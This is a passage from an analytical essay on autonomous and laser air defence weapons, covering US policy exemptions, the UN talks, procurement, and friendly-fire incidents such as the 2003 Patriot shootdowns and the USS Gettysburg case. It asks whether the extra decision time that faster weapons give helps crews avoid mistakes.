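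Many air defences don't need this review. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) lists the exemptions. One covers operator-supervised systems that fire at objects, rather than people, to stop "attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases. Another covers the defence of ships, vehicles and aircraft with people aboard. A laser firing by itself at drones attacking a destroyer would probably qualify. If an operator selects each target, the Pentagon's directive classes the weapon as semi-autonomous, and such weapons generally don't need the review either.

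The Department of Defense has widened these exemptions since 2012, when its directive allowed only "onboard defense of manned platforms". The 2023 revision adds networked defence, in which one ship or vehicle can help protect another. Breaking Defense reports that it also exempts supervised systems that protect unmanned vehicles, provided the systems fire at equipment. Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, comments on the changes.

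Another exemption covers non-lethal, "non-kinetic" force against equipment, and it isn't limited to supervised systems. It might cover a dazzler that blinds a drone's camera, in which case software could use the dazzler by itself without senior review. It is less clear whether the exemption covers a microwave weapon that makes drones crash.

A laser that gave people more time would seem to weaken the case for exempting supervised defences, because an attack is hardly "time-critical" if the crew has time to approve each shot. The effect would be small, though, because slow drones often leave minutes to decide anyway and today's lasers save no time against fast missiles close to the ship. The strongest case for reconsidering the exemption would be a laser powerful enough to stop missiles at 10 km, the range at which the laser in the earlier example gained 11.7 seconds over the slower interceptor.

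The exemption would still apply even then, because it also covers saturation attacks, when a laser's operators would have the least time. The wording also specifies the kind of attack without setting a number of seconds, so buying a faster weapon wouldn't by itself disqualify a defence. If a system did lose its exemption, officials would have to review it, but the loss wouldn't itself ban automatic fire.

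The directive may soon change because President Trump signed a memorandum on 5 June 2026 ordering the Pentagon to update it. The deadline was early September, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, but the 2023 text still appears to be in force as of early December. US Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a rapid revision might shorten testing or reduce commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for a narrower update because people still disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

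Other signs suggest that the Pentagon wants fewer restrictions. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth ordered a policy in January requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. The Pentagon then took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. These actions make a stricter rule for lasers less likely, though neither was about lasers.

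The Pentagon has also disclosed little about which weapons go through the review under its existing directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so outsiders can't check whether any laser has been reviewed.

### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

No treaty specifically governs who or what gives the order to fire. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has a protocol banning lasers designed to blind people permanently. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

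An expert group, the GGE on LAWS, spent 2024 to 2026 drafting possible elements of an agreement on lethal autonomous weapons. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes such a weapon as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person set the target criteria beforehand, or if it only damages objects. That description would include a laser or an Aegis ship firing automatically at drones.

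The draft would not have banned such defences, as long as they could comply with the laws of war. It called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and suggested limits on the types of targets, the area, the duration and the number of engagements. It also called for a way for people to deactivate the weapon in time, or for the weapon to disable itself. A ship's laser could meet most of these terms fairly easily, since it has a short range, fires at military objects and stops when someone turns it off. A cap on the number of engagements would be harder to accept in a saturation attack, because the laser might reach the cap while drones were still coming.

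The experts also debated whether to exclude weapons whose targets a person has already chosen. A United Nations transcript records one delegate objecting to wording that would make the exclusion depend partly on "the moment of engagement". The delegate thought it mattered who had determined the target, not exactly when the attack followed. This matters for lasers because an operator might approve a drone as a target while it is still out of reach, or while the beam is burning the previous one, and the laser would fire some seconds later. Under the delegate's approach, a person would still have made the critical decision.

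The group adopted its final report by consensus in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) says the report kept the requirement for human control and judgement but, after pressure from countries including Russia and the United States, dropped references to predictability, reliability and explainability. Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty, calls the report "significantly watered down". At a later meeting, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia supported human control but said each state should choose the form it takes. Under that approach, a state could count an operator who supervises 50 automatic shots as in control.

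Most governments want to go further. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee on 29 October for negotiations on an agreement. Only five voted against, including Russia, the United States and Israel. The United States and Israel have done more than most countries to put lasers into service.

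The convention's members met in November and did not agree to negotiate a treaty. They told the expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The text became weaker overnight, according to Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). Russia reportedly rejected the word "negotiate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions disappeared. The Swiss president of the conference nevertheless called the outcome a "significant step forward".

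For at least two more years, and probably longer, each country will decide for itself, within the existing laws of war, how much of a laser's firing to automate.

### What buyers ask for

Recent American laser purchases are about cost, numbers and speed of delivery. The Pentagon has awarded two companies contracts for a Joint Laser Weapon System, initially worth $86 million with a ceiling of $847 million. Lawrence (2026), in *After Army commits to Joint Laser Weapon System program by 2028*, reports that the system is meant as a cheaper way to stop drones and cruise missiles while interceptors are scarce. Michael Dodd, the assistant secretary in charge of critical technologies, complained about shooting down $1,000 drones with "multi-million-dollar systems". In September 2026 the Army also ordered LOCUST lasers for $464.8 million from AeroVironment, which expects to deliver dozens.

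Hegseth has ordered faster work on counter-drone weapons too, but the delay he wants to cut is in procurement. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, Vincent (2026) quotes a spokesperson who rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy" in the face of a fast-moving threat. A November memo, covered in Vincent's (2026) *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, is meant to speed up approval of purchases and deployments. Neither measure necessarily shortens the time an operator has to approve a shot. Faster fielding could still affect that time indirectly if crews receive lasers before anyone has settled how to use them.

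On 19 October 2026 the US Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics brought together instructors and other specialists to discuss how ships should use directed-energy weapons. Seapower Magazine's *SMWDC Hosts Directed Energy Working Group at Naval Base San Diego* (2026) quotes Commander Rob Toohig, who wanted sailors to have the "tactics, training and technical understanding" to use the weapons well. That suggests the Navy expects people to stay actively involved in laser engagements. The article doesn't mention who would authorise a shot, or whether crews should use a laser's speed to wait longer before firing.

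### Clearing the beam past aircraft and satellites

A laser operator may also need permission to fire because of what is behind the target. When a beam is aimed up at a drone, any light that misses continues into the sky, where it could injure a pilot's eyes or damage a satellite's sensors.

The US military runs a Laser Clearinghouse, which checks whether planned beams might strike satellites. Units with sufficiently powerful lasers tell it where, when and in which direction they plan to fire, and it sends back the periods when they must keep the beam off. Protecting aircraft requires separate precautions, such as a restricted area or someone watching for approaching planes. The reported closure of the airspace over El Paso because of the LOCUST laser shows how disruptive such precautions can be near an airport.

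Satellite clearance is a human step that interceptors don't need in the same form, though their crews also have to avoid friendly aircraft. It works well for tests, when everyone knows the schedule. In combat, its effect depends on how long the crew can wait. For example, a laser with a 5 km reach and a 5-second dwell has 55 seconds to spare against a drone flying at 50 m/s, so the crew could let a satellite pass and still fire in time. Against a 300 m/s missile it has only 5 seconds to spare, and if the crew had to hold fire for longer than that, they couldn't use the laser.

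Nobody could phone for clearance in those 5 seconds. The crew would need software that stores the forbidden periods and blocks the beam automatically, or standing permission to fire during those periods in self-defence.

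## Whether people decide better when they have more time

Extra seconds prevent a mistake only if the crew learns something in that time. The contact might turn away or answer a call, or somebody who knows what it is might speak up. An operator who spends the time looking at the same wrong symbol on a screen will probably make the same decision. How much another 5, 15 or 60 seconds helps therefore depends on what the crew can find out and whether they will then overrule the computer.

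### What an experiment could measure

Researchers could test this by showing trained operators a series of contacts, giving them computer advice that is sometimes wrong, and varying how long they have to answer. The key result would be how often the operators accept wrong advice with 5, 15 or 60 seconds to think.

NAVSEA's simulated trial of a decision aid for laser operators came fairly close to testing whether more time improves decisions, but its reported result compares a person and machine together with either one alone, rather than the same person with more and less time. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, examines people's tendency to accept a computer's answer without enough checking. It compares the Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis, but a case study of two organisations can't isolate the effect of time.

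A laboratory task would also leave some doubt about how real crews decide. Volunteers know that nobody will die if they are wrong. To collect enough errors in an afternoon, researchers have to make the advice wrong quite often, which puts people on their guard. An American general described Patriot duty as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and a real crew may see correct tracks for months before the first bad one.

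That remark appears in Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and concludes that people are very poor at supervising automated systems, because they struggle to stay alert and to keep track of the wider situation. Both problems begin long before an alarm, so a few more seconds after the alarm can only partly make up for them.

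Accidents show how real crews behave, though no accident has a comparison group with more time.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The best evidence that extra time helps comes from early in the Iraq war. On the night of 22 March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) found that the battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, and that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

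The crew did make one check, an electronic query known as identification friend or foe (IFF), which a friendly aircraft answers automatically. They got no reply. The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the pilots no warning. The battery also lacked the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach their headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

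Querying the faulty equipment again would still have produced no reply, but watching the aircraft would have helped because its path was about to change.

A faster interceptor could have given the crew some of that time to watch. FlightGlobal reports that they fired at a range of 25 km. Suppose the Tornado was flying at 250 m/s and the crew could safely have let it come within 10 km before destroying it. An interceptor averaging 600 m/s could then have launched about 43 seconds later than the actual one, and one averaging 1,200 m/s about 52 seconds later, so even the slower interceptor would have allowed most of the wait. The speeds and the 10 km limit are illustrative, and a crew who believed a missile was coming at them had good reason not to let it get so close.

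The Army had also trained its crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and the training had not focused on recognising false alarms. A crew trained this way might have fired just as early with a faster interceptor, which would only have reached the Tornado sooner.

In a review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board (2005) found that this trust was poorly suited to the conditions. Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 missions in 30 days, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. As an illustration, if the software mistook one friendly flight in 5,000 for a missile, it would produce about eight false alarms alongside nine real ones. Its alarms would then be correct only about half the time, even though it classified 99.98% of friendly flights correctly. The actual record was better but still bad. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts mistaken attacks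 on friendly aircraft at 18% of Patriot's engagements, or two out of 11.

The second of these mistakes happened in April 2003, after commanders had added a delay. They told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the system fired. Then radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. By Hawley's account, the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending only for them to prepare to fire. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no ballistic missile with its own seeker, locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet instead, and killed the pilot.

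More time might not have saved this pilot, because the officer didn't realise that the order amounted to an order to fire. An Army board, however, thought there was enough evidence to stop the engagement after launch, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley calls the board's conclusion hindsight bias. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports official findings that operators at two batteries and a command centre all took the Hornet for an Iraqi missile, so a call between them would probably have reinforced the error.

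*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, traces Patriot's computer malfunction to a gap between the Army's users and the contractors who wrote the software. It argues that a better organisational culture in the Army would not have prevented the malfunction. The British inquiry supports part of this, since it blamed the computer's very broad criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile. But it also blamed training and firing doctrine, and a crew with different training could have used their minute to question the computer's classification.

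### USS Gettysburg, December 2024

The US Navy's most recent case is harder to blame on a lack of time. Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two Standard Missile-2 interceptors at two American F/A-18 Super Hornets that were preparing to land on the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman. The first hit its target after the crew had ejected. The second passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the cruiser had misidentified the first jet as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, like others fired at the ships.

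Much of the information that should have corrected this was missing or wrong. The ship's IFF equipment had been failing on and off, and the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working. The data link that shares aircraft positions had also been unreliable and was down for about three hours that evening. A helicopter landing had forced the ship to reduce its radar coverage until shortly before the shots. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), observers on the cruiser believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, and the ship's systems showed the two jets as "unknown".

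Even so, the Navy's investigators concluded that sailors across the group of ships "possessed sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident", according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. This means that other people could have corrected the captain but didn't do so forcefully enough. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that the investigators also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology and called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent".

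Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* describes how the information may have been lost. Its writer, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, relied on unnamed sources and wrote before the Navy released its findings, so the details are uncertain. Eyer says one operator on the cruiser identified the jet from its radar signals but reported this by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the computer. Someone on the carrier said over the radio that the jet was friendly, but not insistently enough. If this is right, 5 more seconds might have saved the aircraft if someone had used them to speak up more forcefully, but even an extra minute would have made no difference if nobody spoke.

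Events after the first shot support that reading. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Yet the officer supervising the battle for the strike group gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. The second missile launched within about a minute of the first, so a prompt order might have stopped it. The investigators found that the admiral in charge should have intervened before the second shot.

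The reports by TWZ and Air Force Times don't give how many seconds the captain had before the first shot, but they do show how little the ships had practised together. Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists the lack of joint training among the causes, along with poor cohesion and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The Navy has since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis, including an IFF problem that also affected other ships.

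### Kuwait, March 2026

Air defenders made at least one confirmed mistake in the 2026 war with Iran, but too little is known about it to judge how the time available affected the decision. U.S. Central Command's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) reported that Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected safely, and Kuwait acknowledged the incident.

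The announcement didn't name the weapon. TWZ's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Hornet Responsible For Shooting Down Three USAF F-15E Strike Eagles* relays a report, attributed to three unnamed people, that one Kuwaiti fighter fired three missiles while Iranian drones were entering the country. Air Data News says that the damage suggests a hit from behind and that neither military had confirmed the report. If the report is correct, the pilot had a chance to stop after the first missile and another after the second. There is no public account of what the pilot believed or how long the decision took.

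### The laser firings near El Paso

Two laser firings in Texas in February 2026 suggest that lasers don't prevent this kind of mistake, even when the target is slow. In the first, someone near El Paso fired a counter-drone laser at what they took for a Mexican cartel's drone. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) closed the airspace over the city on 11 February.

Accounts conflict on who fired the laser and how many balloons there were. An unnamed official quoted by Michigan Public (2026) said the Pentagon had let US Customs and Border Protection use the laser, and that the agency shot down what now appears to have been a shiny plastic (Mylar) party balloon. TWZ's *Airspace closure over laser weapon use a glaring example of drone defense* also says the agency's staff fired at a balloon. But Fox News' *US military shot down party balloon near El Paso after drone suspicion* cites an official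 who said the military shot it down. AirlineGeeks' *Anti-Drone Laser Linked to Surprise El Paso Shutdown* relays an NBC report of several balloons.

It isn't certain that the laser brought anything down. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, wrote that nobody outside knew whether the firing had succeeded. But Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy said that a cartel drone had crossed the border and the government had "neutralized" the threat. Veronica Escobar, who represents El Paso in Congress, doubted this.

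The balloon is the more likely explanation, because several news organisations heard it from their own sources and the account embarrassed the government those sources worked for. But most of the sources are anonymous and may overlap. Lethbridge Herald's *What to know about the counter drone technology that triggered the closure* (2026), a news agency report, says that the details "aren't entirely clear" but that the border agency used the laser without coordination.

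It is also unclear how long the operators watched the object before firing. If it was a balloon, they probably had minutes, because a balloon drifting at 5 m/s would take more than five minutes to cross 1.6 km, the rough range of a shipboard laser. In that time an operator could check whether the object was moving with the wind, as a balloon would. These figures are illustrative, but they suggest that the crew had enough time and still didn't identify the object correctly.

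In the second firing, on 26 February, the US military used a laser to shoot down a Customs and Border Protection drone. Michigan Public's *US military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026) says it isn't clear why the military used the laser. The FAA closed more airspace in response. *Our heads are exploding* (Funk and Toropin, 2026) reports accusations of "incompetence".

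This time the target really was a drone, so a closer look would have confirmed that but not shown whose it was. The crew needed a shared list of government flights, or someone at the border agency to call. A minute might have been enough for that call, but even an hour would not have helped much without a number to ring and someone on duty to answer.

No official findings about either firing seem to have appeared by the summer. Shepardson (2026), in *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*, reports that in March Senator Tammy Duckworth asked three government inspectors to investigate. Lopez (2026), in *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport*, reports that Vasquez was still pressing for a report in June.

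The military has kept using lasers at the border. In September, military officials said that one had brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks, according to CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%*. That count doesn't show how many harmless objects the operators examined and correctly left alone, which we would need to know to judge whether they now identify targets better.

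### What the laser's telescope adds

A laser weapon's telescope could help with some of these mistakes, whatever the speed of the beam. The smallest detail that a perfect telescope can make out depends on its width and on the wavelength of the light:

> Smallest visible detail ≈ 1.22 × wavelength × distance ÷ telescope width

A telescope 30 cm wide, with an infrared camera that works at 4 micrometres and can see warm objects at night, could make out details of about 16 cm at 10 km. If turbulent air blurred this to 50 cm, a Super Hornet's wings, nearly 14 m across, would still span about 27 of these details, while the body of a typical anti-ship missile seen head-on would be smaller than one, so even a blurred picture should be enough to tell a fighter from a missile. At 25 km, the range at which the Patriot crew fired, the same blur would hide anything smaller than 1.25 m, but a jet's wings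 should still be visible. These figures are illustrative and assume no cloud or thick haze.

The operator can also see much farther through the telescope than the beam can do damage. If the operator can recognise a 38.5 m/s drone at 5 km and the laser reaches 1.6 km, the operator has 88 seconds to study the drone before it comes within the laser's range. That is far more time than changing weapons saved in the close-defence examples.

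At El Paso, the operators presumably had the laser's cameras trained on the object, but by most accounts they still mistook a balloon for a drone. A picture helps only if the operator knows what to look for and is prepared to change their mind. The telescope can also examine only one contact at a time, and it can't show who owns a drone when both sides use similar models. Since the benefit comes from the camera, a navy could get it by fitting a good camera without a laser.

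### Time to call, check and consult

Supporters of faster weapons can fairly reply that every remedy in these cases takes time. A crew can't call another unit, wait for an answer and think about it if the missile arrives first. The next table gives rough judgements, based on the incidents, of what each amount of extra time might allow.

| Extra time | What a prepared crew could do | Where it might have helped |
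|---|---|---|
| 5 s | Look again at the picture, or hear one spoken warning | Gettysburg, if somebody had spoken up clearly |
| 15 s | Ask a person who is already on the line | Gettysburg's second shot |
| 60 s | Watch for a change of course, or call another unit | The Tornado, and perhaps the border agency's drone |

Time works together with the other conditions, and a simple formula shows how:

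> Chance of catching a mistake = chance that the check would reveal it × chance of finishing the check in time × chance that the crew acts on the result

Suppose, for illustration, that the three chances are 80%, 50% and 70%. The crew then catches 28% of mistakes. Enough extra time to finish every check would double that to 56%. But if the check can't reveal the mistake, as when a friendly aircraft's IFF has failed, the crew won't catch it however much time they have. In practice the three chances affect one another, since people in a hurry may be less willing to question the computer.

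Checks can also let real threats through. Of Patriot's 11 engagements in 2003, nine were against enemy missiles and two were against friendly aircraft by mistake. A check that recognised 90% of friendly aircraft but wrongly cleared 5% of missiles would, on average, have prevented 1.8 of the two mistakes and let through 0.45 of the nine missiles. Whether such a check is worth using depends on what the missiles carry and where they would land.

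After the Hornet's loss, the US Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. No more ballistic missiles arrived, so the rule was never tested against them. Hawley doubts it would have worked, because there is often too little time to get approval. A faster interceptor might make such a rule workable when the crew is only a few seconds short.

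Practice can make consultation faster too. If a crew cuts a call to another unit from 40 seconds to 10 by keeping the line open and agreeing on the wording beforehand, it has 30 more seconds to think. By comparison, doubling the interceptor's speed gained 1.7 seconds when a ship had to stop a missile 2 km away.
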